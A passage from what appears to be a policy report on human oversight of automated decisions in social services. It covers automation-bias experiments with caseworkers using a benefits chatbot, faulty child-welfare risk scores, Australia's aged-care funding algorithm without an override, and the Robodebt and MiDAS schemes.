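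In an earlier simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1992), pilots had an engine fire, and an automated checklist told them to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake. All of this evidence comes from aviation and medicine, where people use reliable automation every day and have learned to trust it.

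### Caseworkers with a food-benefit chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test in social services. Its 125 caseworkers came from non-profit organisations, and most help clients in Los Angeles apply for a dozen or more public programmes. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food benefits without looking anything up.

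One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income, which can raise her benefit. An older client can, but a younger one who isn't legally disabled can't. The questions were hard because Gosciak and colleagues based them on mistakes that government officials make. Caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work.

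Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The suggestions came from real language models, but the researchers chose which caseworkers saw right ones and which saw wrong ones, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% to 100%. The results stay useful as models improve because they show how people respond to a chatbot of a given accuracy.

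Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with suggestions averaged 70%, and the better the chatbot, the more they gained:

- With a chatbot that was 53–73% accurate, they got 57% right.
- With one that was 80–93% accurate, they got 73% right.
- With one that was 96–100% accurate, they got 76% right.

The last two figures are very close, although the chatbot had improved a good deal. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Even when every suggestion was right, and copying them would have scored 100%, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

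The same caseworkers also followed the chatbot's bad advice. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had both a correct and a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. On the easy questions, they got 75% right without help but only about 30% with a wrong suggestion.

The caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad, which probably explains both their over-reliance and their under-reliance. The correlation between their chatbot's actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They didn't follow the best chatbots significantly more often than the worst.

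A rough calculation suggests that caseworkers barely distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones. It assumes that a caseworker either takes the suggestion or answers as she would have without it, and that her choice doesn't depend on whether she knows the answer. Under those assumptions, the scores on those 35 questions imply that caseworkers took about 56% of the correct suggestions and 51% of the wrong ones. They would have agreed with correct suggestions more often than that, because they would sometimes have given the same answer anyway.

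In this experiment, caseworkers who trusted their chatbot did better than those who doubted it, regardless of how accurate it was. Even the worst chatbot was 53% accurate, slightly better than the average caseworker working alone, so following it more often tended to raise caseworkers' scores. Following a chatbot less accurate than its user would do harm, and these caseworkers showed little sign that they would notice the difference.

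Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about real offices. A real caseworker could look up the rule, and the chatbot that inspired the study links to its sources, which the test suggestions did not. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong suggestions, and some chatbot errors are easier to spot. On the other hand, a real caseworker has a client waiting and may have less time to check. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check, which Gosciak and colleagues think may reflect normal working conditions. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

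The suggestions didn't save time. Caseworkers took about 37 seconds over a typical question with them and 38 seconds without.

### How accurate a chatbot has to be

These scores make it possible to work out how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps more than it harms. If a fraction *p* of its suggestions are right, caseworkers' expected score is

*p* × (score with a correct suggestion) + (1 − *p*) × (score with a wrong one).

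The chatbot neither helps nor hurts workers' scores overall when this equals their score without help. Across all 35 questions, 72.9*p* + 18.5(1 − *p*) = 38, so *p* is about 0.36. The last column of the table gives this value of *p* for each level of difficulty.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |
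| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Even an inaccurate chatbot helps caseworkers with hard questions, because they get few of those right on their own. It helps with easy questions only if more than 80% of its answers are correct.

The calculation rests on some assumptions:

- A suggestion has the same effect however accurate the chatbot is overall. The steady rate of agreement supports this.
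- The accuracy that counts is the chatbot's accuracy on that kind of question. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time overall could still be below 81% on the easy ones, though its errors probably fall more often on the hard ones.
- Every wrong answer does equal harm. In practice, telling an eligible mother not to apply is much worse than telling her to bring a document she doesn't need.
- The figures carry over to other questions. The easy row depends on only four, so its 81% could be well off.

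Gosciak and colleagues also tested the chatbot that the company Nava had built for caseworkers. It got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when they asked the questions without answer options, as a caseworker would. If it were 76% accurate on every kind of question, caseworkers' accuracy would fall by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and rise by about 32 on hard ones. Their average accuracy would still rise unless more than nine in ten questions were easy.

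At 85% accuracy, again using the scores for all 35 questions, the chatbot would produce about 297 extra right answers in every 1,000 questions and turn about 29 right answers into wrong ones. Most agencies would accept that trade-off. But in those 29 cases, the caseworker knew the right answer and abandoned it because of the chatbot, and the client will probably never find out.

These caseworkers only advise clients. Officials decide the claims, so they could still correct some of the mistakes. But a client whose caseworker wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify may not apply, and then no official would see the mistake.

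### Dutch officials who overruled the algorithm

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, none of which found automation bias. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation from the personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose between following the score and following the evaluation.

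Most went with the written evaluation. The table shows how many chose to dismiss the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc link this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The government had resigned over the scandal a few weeks before the survey. Civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant difference in their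 willingness to follow the two kinds of advice.

This finding need not contradict the California experiment, because the two studies tested different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gives the same advice, while Gosciak and colleagues asked whether wrong advice makes people do worse than no advice. The caseworkers might have followed wrong suggestions from a senior colleague just as readily.

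The two groups also differed in the evidence they had in front of them. The Dutch participants could see the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, so the weak form of automation bias could hardly arise. The experiments mostly tested the strong form and found little of it. The caseworkers could check the chatbot only against what they remembered of the rules. Some of their errors may not count as automation bias under the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, but they were still over-reliance and could still lose a client money.

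The Dutch participants may have been wrong to overrule the score. Their instructions said that it predicted performance with 95% accuracy. If they believed that, most of them ignored very good evidence and so under-relied on the score. The experiments had no correct answer to check their decisions against.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow advice selectively, when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others. In the second, 12.3% of citizens of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher when the surname was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch. The evidence is modest, because the difference is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that any bias runs against the minority teacher. Participants were no more selective with the algorithm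 than with the human consultants, and if anything the gap was larger with the consultants.

Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often (5.0% against 8.3%). They may have become more alert to discrimination after the scandal, or more careful about how they answered a government-linked panel's survey. The finding about citizens is still a concern for human review, because a reviewer who accepts a harsh score for a minority client but questions the same score for someone else adds her own prejudice to any already in the algorithm.

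### Call workers with faulty scores

Participants in both sets of experiments knew that no real client would suffer. Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline provides evidence from real cases, because a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score for more than a year. When the software calculated a score during a call, it sometimes read facts in the family's records as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores workers saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the scores they should have seen.

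The system marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" to investigate, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated only 66% of these cases overall, and 57% of those where the fault had caused the mandatory label, so they resisted the wrong labels somewhat more often.

Workers did better when the score was too low, which is the more dangerous mistake for a child. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

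The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated families in the same band of scores, the agency later offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

The call workers may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. They could have listened to the caller, read the file and formed a view that happened to agree with the correct score. But they weren't ignoring the tool, because their decisions followed its risk ratings more closely after it was introduced than before. The outcome for the child is the same whether the worker spotted the error or had better evidence.

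*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests several reasons for the workers' success. They could open the same records that the software had misread, and had time to do so. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also gave only a number, with no summary of the facts behind it. A summary might have revealed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers they didn't need to look at the records.

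One limit of the study is that workers rarely faced a large error, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The study also counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model should have displayed, whether or not it was accurate about the child. A worker could have good reasons to investigate a family whose correct score was moderate.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the studies seems to come from whether people had independent evidence. The call workers had the caller and the records, and the Dutch participants had the written evaluation, while the California caseworkers had only their memories. Green's critique of human oversight therefore applies more strongly to the caseworkers than to the call workers.

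Whether a study finds automation bias may also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments from many fields. Nine of them found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias gave experts a task from their own work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much less of it. People may check a machine more carefully when they know the subject and care about the result.

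That pattern is encouraging, but it comes from few studies, and the California caseworkers don't fit it well. They were trained, and the questions were about a programme they help clients with, but a wrong suggestion still halved their score. Knowing the field in general is evidently not enough if a worker doesn't know the particular rule.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from human-AI teams, mostly from outside social services. According to Gosciak and colleagues' summary, it found that a person and an AI system working together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. The caseworkers with near-perfect chatbots are a clear example, scoring 76% where the chatbot alone would have scored at least 96%.

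This is a good reason to remove the person and let the machine act alone if the agency knows that its system is better than its staff on the cases they really get. Agencies often don't know this. Allegheny County, for example, ran a faulty system for months without realising. The comparison also leaves out staff with no tool, which is the alternative many agencies face. Caseworkers with even the weakest chatbots did better than caseworkers without one.

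### Whether workers lose the skill to check

The Allegheny call workers had experience working without a score. Nobody knows whether new hotline workers, who have never worked without one, would catch the same errors. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the gradual loss of skill as a recognised long-term effect of automation bias. This loss would make errors harder to catch each year, as experienced staff retire and their replacements learn the job from the tool's answers.

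Testing whether using AI weakens workers' own skills requires taking the tool away. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes a suitable design from outside social services, with 78 professional data labellers. Two groups of 26 first worked with AI recommendations and then without them, while a third group worked by hand throughout. If people who used the AI do worse in the second stage than those who never had it, they have lost some skill or failed to build it. One AI system made few recommendations but was usually right, and the other flagged nearly everything that might matter, so the design can also show whether the effect on skill depends on the kind of help.

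A child-welfare agency could do something similar with past cases. It could train some new staff without the score for their first months, train others with it, and then ask both groups to assess the same old files unaided. The agency would lose some of the tool's benefits during training, but it would learn whether it could still function if the software failed.

### Remedies and what they cost

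Warnings are the easiest remedy to introduce, but perhaps the least effective. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a warning about the limitations of the COMPAS risk score. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested such a warning experimentally. Gosciak and colleagues cite their work among studies that offer only limited evidence that warnings help, and add that a warning can also make people distrust accurate advice.

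This side effect can easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose a chatbot is 85% accurate, and a warning cuts the share of its suggestions that caseworkers accept from 50% to 40%, for right and wrong suggestions alike. In every 1,000 answers to questions like the 35 above, caseworkers would avoid about 6 errors but lose about 53 correct answers. The Dutch scandal may have worked like a strong warning. It made civil servants less willing to follow the algorithm, but the experiment can't show that they became better at telling when it was wrong.

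Citations look more promising, because a caseworker who can click through to the rule has the independent evidence that the California participants lacked. An experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025) found that citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers, which is an improvement only if the answers are right or people check them. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether citations make caseworkers more accurate, and they note that staff may not have the time or motivation to check.

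Nava's own chatbot provides citations. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports on a 14-week pilot of it with 61 caseworkers in six organisations. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time, and the heaviest users were at sites that took an active part in training and kept encouraging staff. The pilot suggests that under-reliance in practice may mean not opening the tool at all. The company's headline claim that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40% comes from the experiment with hypothetical questions, not the pilot.

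Showing workers how confident the system is in each answer could help them decide which answers to check. But Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), cited by Gosciak and colleagues, found that confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and the system make the same kinds of mistake. Explanations have a similar weakness. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

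Workers who decide before they see the system's answer, as the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends, have something to compare it with. In the question-answering game described earlier, teams formed an answer first and seldom gave up a correct one after seeing the AI's. But no comparison group saw the AI's answer straight away, so the game doesn't show that deciding first was the reason.

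Having workers decide before they see the machine's answer also takes longer, and when the two disagree, the worker learns only that at least one of them is wrong. If a caseworker gets 38% of questions right, a chatbot gets 85% right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chatbot will be right in about nine out of ten cases where only one of them is. A caseworker who always kept her first answer would be wrong in most of those cases. The disagreement is useful if it prompts her to look up the rule, so the agency has to give her time for that as well.

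Jovchevski and colleagues propose software that slows users down to make them think again before they accept a recommendation. They call one version a "reflection machine", and another would use "defeaters", the philosophical term for reasons to doubt a belief. Such a prompt could at least help workers with the strong form of automation bias, who have already seen the contrary evidence. But a worker who has to dismiss the same prompt 20 times a day may soon stop reading it.

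*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews experiments in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on what they are accountable for. Fear of blame already gives child-welfare workers a reason to follow a score, so a supervisor would also need to ask what they read before agreeing with the score.

An agency can plant errors to find out how many its reviewers catch. The California experiment was in effect such a test, and at 37 seconds a question it took each caseworker about half an hour. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) is a careful example, in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated figures on companies' carbon emissions. Experts had already established the correct figures, so the researchers could score every answer. They also asked participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task, so that the questions would not influence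 their behaviour. An agency could use the same method to find out whether staff who like the tool miss more of its errors. Measuring missed errors doesn't prevent them, and these tests don't show whether planting errors regularly keeps caseworkers alert, as it is supposed to do for airport screeners.

Given the break-even figures, an agency could instead have the chatbot offer suggestions only on questions that staff find hard. Caseworkers would keep most of the gains and would no longer get questions wrong that they could have answered correctly on their own. But it is difficult to predict which questions staff will find hard. Gosciak and colleagues had experts in food-benefit rules label each question as easy, medium or hard beforehand, and about half of the labels did not match how caseworkers did. An agency would first have to test its own staff without the chatbot, and repeat the test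 whenever the rules changed.

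## Care and benefit decisions that staff cannot change

The Allegheny hotline workers often made good decisions despite faulty risk scores because they were free to disagree with the scores. Other agencies have removed that freedom. Australia's home care programme is a well-documented recent case. Its assessors are in much the same position as the nurse who thought a disabled man needed more than 24 hours of care a week but couldn't change the figure. Two older systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, wrongly demanded money from many thousands of people before their governments stopped them.

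### How the Australian tool sets a funding level

Support at Home began on 1 November 2025 and pays for services that help older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor fills in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), and an algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based, so it resembles the nurse's program more than a chatbot. Internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, together with officials' evidence to a Senate inquiry, show the main steps:

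1. An assessor interviews the older person, usually face to face but by phone in about 24% of cases. The process can take three hours for someone with complex needs.
2. She enters the answers. Where they call for it, she also uses one or more of 11 clinical tests, such as scales for mobility, memory or depression. She can add notes in her own words, but the algorithm doesn't use them.
3. The algorithm works out what the person is able to do, and then how well their existing help meets their needs.
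4. It adjusts for "compounding factors" that make this person's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help. The adjustment uses regression equations, which are formulas that give each factor a weight.
5. The person is found ineligible, referred to a more basic programme or given one of eight Support at Home levels. A second algorithm decides how urgently they need the help.
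6. A delegate, who has the legal power to make the decision, checks the form and approves the level. Neither she nor the assessor can choose a different one.
7. The assessor writes a support plan that fits the funding.

Suppose a man can wash himself, but his only shower is at the bottom of steep outdoor steps. The assessor describes the steps in her notes. If no question on the form covers them, they can influence how he spends his funding but not how much he gets.

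According to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, annual funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106, and a result one level too low can cost someone A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

According to the same article, the designers decided how much support each set of answers should lead to by having experts read assessments and estimate how much each person would need. Ideally, they would have recorded the care that people with different needs received and checked whether it kept them well, but the article found no public evidence that anyone did this. An algorithm built from experts' estimates can at best reproduce their typical opinion, and the experts may disagree with one another or be wrong.

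The article also warns that the errors of the 11 tests compound. If each test were independently wrong 5% of the time, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95¹¹). But most people don't take all 11, and one wrong result may not move someone to another level.

### Why the government removed the override

Assessors could override the algorithm in an early trial. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* cites officials' evidence that the government decided to remove this power while preparing the 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have learned of the decision much later. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, says they had been told to expect an override. On 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department issued a manual telling them not to use the override to change someone's level of ongoing home support. They could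 still use it to recommend a nursing home or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care.

The department's main reason was consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20–25% of the packages assessors approved in 2024–25 were at the highest of the four old levels, but the figure reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Some places have frailer populations, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The gap is reasonable evidence that the old system was noisy or that assessors had developed different local habits.

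Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent home care funds as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people also leave money unspent when they can't find a provider. When critics later complained that the government had underspent its aged care budget, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity.

The second reason, given in the department's talking points for assessment organisations, was that the Aged Care Rules 2025 set the criteria for each level and don't allow a different level. That explains why a delegate must accept the result, but not why the government wrote the rules without an exception.

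To reassure assessors, the talking points also said that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The department had collected the data in a three-month trial in 2023 and asked Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review it. The firm advised that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. It also took into account that a person might still make the final decision, and did not examine whether the algorithm would work well enough without a person doing so.

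The sample was also less informative than its size suggests. Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial completed the scales for depression or incontinence, which is under 660 people for each. Most of the others probably didn't need these tests, but any weight that depends on these scales would be based on data from a small group.

Officials later admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. The department also says it used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to refine the algorithm. These could show how common each answer is, but not whether a level was right, unless somebody judged that separately.

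At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that the delegate checks that the form accurately describes the person. This protects against a careless assessor, but it doesn't help if the form is accurate and the level is still wrong.

### Requests for review

The department answered complaints partly by blaming the assessors. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objects that the department had forbidden assessors to correct the algorithm's mistakes. An agency that blames every wrong result on data entry will never look for a fault in the formula, although bad data does cause some wrong results and Pugh was right that the tool depends on what people enter.

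Anyone who disagrees with a decision has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests since the launch, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of the 989.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
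| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not itemised | 65 |

The success rate depends on which cases are counted. The department changed 22% of all decisions it finalised, but 59% of those it either upheld or changed. At the earlier Senate hearing, it had reported changing 24 of 181, or 13%.

None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate, because people who seek review are not a random sample. People who got too much money have no reason to complain, and those who got too little may be too ill to write a letter or may not know that they were entitled to more. Suppose the algorithm assesses 100,000 people and 1,000 ask for a review, of whom 600 succeed. It could have underfunded 1,000 people, most of whom asked for a review, or 30,000, of whom hardly any did.

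A successful review doesn't necessarily mean the formula was wrong, since the assessor may have left out a diagnosis. A reviewer may also uphold a level she thinks is too low because she has to apply the same rules.

### The government's partial fixes

The government has made several changes without giving assessors an override. On 3 June 2026, it announced a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly failed to account for how quickly they were deteriorating. This should help them, but people with other fast-moving illnesses have to wait until someone notices the same problem in their cases.

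The department also let assessors edit an assessment after seeing the result. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* considered this inefficient. Editing is useful if the assessor has made a mistake. But if she entered everything correctly and still thinks the level is too low, she can only raise it by falsifying the record to show the man as less able than he is. The false entry could also mislead the department when it uses the data to refine the algorithm.

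Under a procedure announced in July, assessors can refer complex cases to the department. On 16 October the government announced another review route for exceptional circumstances and said it expects to open it in January 2027. It has also promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report in the first half of 2027. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* covers the budget measure for re-examining the tool.

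### The Ombudsman and the Senate committee

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published his report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably. He also found that its trials and consultations had covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to Orange City Life, a local news outlet, Anderson concluded that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them.

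The department had also not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays the Guardian's coverage. This complicates the case for letting assessors override the algorithm, because an unqualified assessor's disagreement is much weaker evidence that the algorithm is wrong.

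Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that one family told the Ombudsman about a mother with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. When someone with such a disease is given a low priority, their condition can worsen before help arrives. This one case doesn't show how often that happens, and the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many people got a wrong one.

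The most important of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower route for complex cases. Ministers said they would consider the report carefully.

In November, a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. This was one of 19 recommendations in an interim report on the whole programme, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators argued that the tools often underestimate people's needs. Senators from the governing Labor Party reserved further comment until the final report, which the committee has postponed to November 2027.

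The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill that would restore the override. It would also let anyone assessed since the launch ask for a new assessment if they believe the algorithm was wrong. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

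Some harm may come from parts of the programme other than the IAT. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits, higher prices and the structure of client payments as factors that too often speed up older people's decline. For example, a woman may have the right funding level but go without care for months because she has no provider.

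### Robodebt's averages

Ruston and other critics compare the IAT with Robodebt, a scheme that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. A computer compared the yearly income recorded by the tax office with the fortnightly income that people had declared while on benefits. If the figures didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain, often with payslips several years old. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system spread their yearly income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

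In this invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. She declares all of this correctly. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and claimants lose 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn above A$150.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
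|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her real income | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the average | Not claimed | A$175 |

The system calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of the last 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,525, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income, which people who need benefits for part of a year usually don't have.

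The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law required the agency to use what people had earned in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income would not comply. The commission also found that frontline staff had seen the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain how the system was raising false debts, but the scheme continued for more than two years after her letter.

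In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and had to repay it. The commission calculated that the scheme had cost the government over half a billion dollars more than it saved. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

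### MiDAS and false accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar arithmetic mistake and also accused claimants of dishonesty. From October 2013 until 2015, its MiDAS system searched claims for discrepancies and could issue a finding of fraud without any staff looking at the case. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the system could spread that pay evenly over the weeks, so a man who had worked in January and February and truthfully reported no earnings in March could appear to have lied.

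The agency sent suspects a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could treat them as guilty. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

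The agency eventually rechecked 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. A later full review, completed in 2017, found that 85% of 40,195 such findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part.

These percentages cover only people the agency had accused, not everyone who claimed unemployment benefits. But they are much more informative than Australia's review figures because the agency rechecked the cases itself instead of relying on people to appeal.

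### How one mistake reaches so many people

In Robodebt and MiDAS, a single misuse of averaging harmed people across a whole country or state because the computer applied it wherever the data matched. Such a rule may even have been correct once. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* (2025) summarises an August 2025 report by Australia's Ombudsman on benefits that were cancelled automatically, without regard to jobseekers' circumstances. The title of the Ombudsman's report includes the phrase "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

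Staff are often the first to suspect such a mistake, because they see both the result and the person. If they can override the system, each override also leaves a record. Suppose 500 assessors usually override 2% of results, and after a software update they override 15%. A manager can see within a week that something has changed. If the assessors cannot override results, they may be just as worried, but the manager has no figures that show it. Australian officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results, and the Ombudsman found that the department made too little use of complaints to find faults.

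The client then has to detect the error, even though she has the least information and the most to lose. Under Robodebt, she had to prove what she had earned years before, and under MiDAS, she had to answer a questionnaire she might never see. The IAT is milder because it doesn't involve accusations or demands for repayment. But an 85-year-old with dementia has only 28 days to challenge a result, and she may not know which answers produced it.

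The comparison with Robodebt fairly describes how the system is organised, but it goes too far if it implies that the IAT is known to be wrong on the same scale. Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful, and simple arithmetic could show why it failed. The IAT's levels follow rules that the government put into law, and nobody has yet measured how often they leave people with the wrong amount of care.

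### Whether restoring the override would help

The government has a serious argument against simply restoring the old discretion. Some assessors are more generous than others, and a client whose daughter can argue their case well may get more help than one who lives alone. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026, so generosity to one client can delay care for another.

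If assessors raised one in ten of the roughly 390,000 people with ongoing packages by a single level, at an average of A$10,000 each, the programme would cost about A$390 million more a year. That is less than 1% of the A$44 billion aged care budget, but it would pay for 13,000 new packages of A$30,000 each. The shortage of providers may currently matter more than the shortage of money, since one MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year.

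Removing the override doesn't remove favouritism, though. The assessor still decides whether a man who dresses slowly "needs help" or manages alone, and an assessor who likes him can choose the answer that gets him more money without anyone knowing. An override is easier to police because it is visible. The Australian software already prompts assessors for a reason when they use the override for its remaining purposes, and the department monitors its use. The department could extend both checks to overrides of funding levels, require a second clinician to approve large increases, and investigate assessors who override far more often than their colleagues.

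Overrides also take less time than the alternatives. Correcting a level while the case is still open may take an assessor ten minutes. A formal review needs another official to reconstruct the case, and a new assessment could take another three hours. About 113,000 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Audit Office.

None of these cases shows that restoring overrides makes decisions more accurate. The Ombudsman argued for an override on grounds of fairness and law, and did not compare assessors' judgments with the algorithm's. In Robodebt, ending the averaging was much more important than letting staff correct debts one at a time. In Michigan, findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as the automatic ones, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Staff involvement was clearly not enough, since 44% of the accusations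 made with it were still false.

Australia could get better evidence at little cost. For six months, before seeing the algorithm's result, assessors could record the level they would choose, without changing anyone's funding. Independent clinicians could then review a random sample of cases where the two levels differed, without knowing which was the assessor's. If the clinicians usually agreed with the assessors, the department could let assessors override the algorithm in some randomly chosen regions and compare falls, hospital admissions and moves into nursing homes with those elsewhere. If they usually agreed with the algorithm, the government would have a much better reason than consistency for letting the algorithm's results stand in ordinary cases.

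## Counselling by chatbot without a counsellor

When someone talks to a chatbot about their problems, usually no staff member takes part or reads the conversation afterwards. Australia's assessors can't change a funding level, but they meet the client.

### Therapy products and general chatbots

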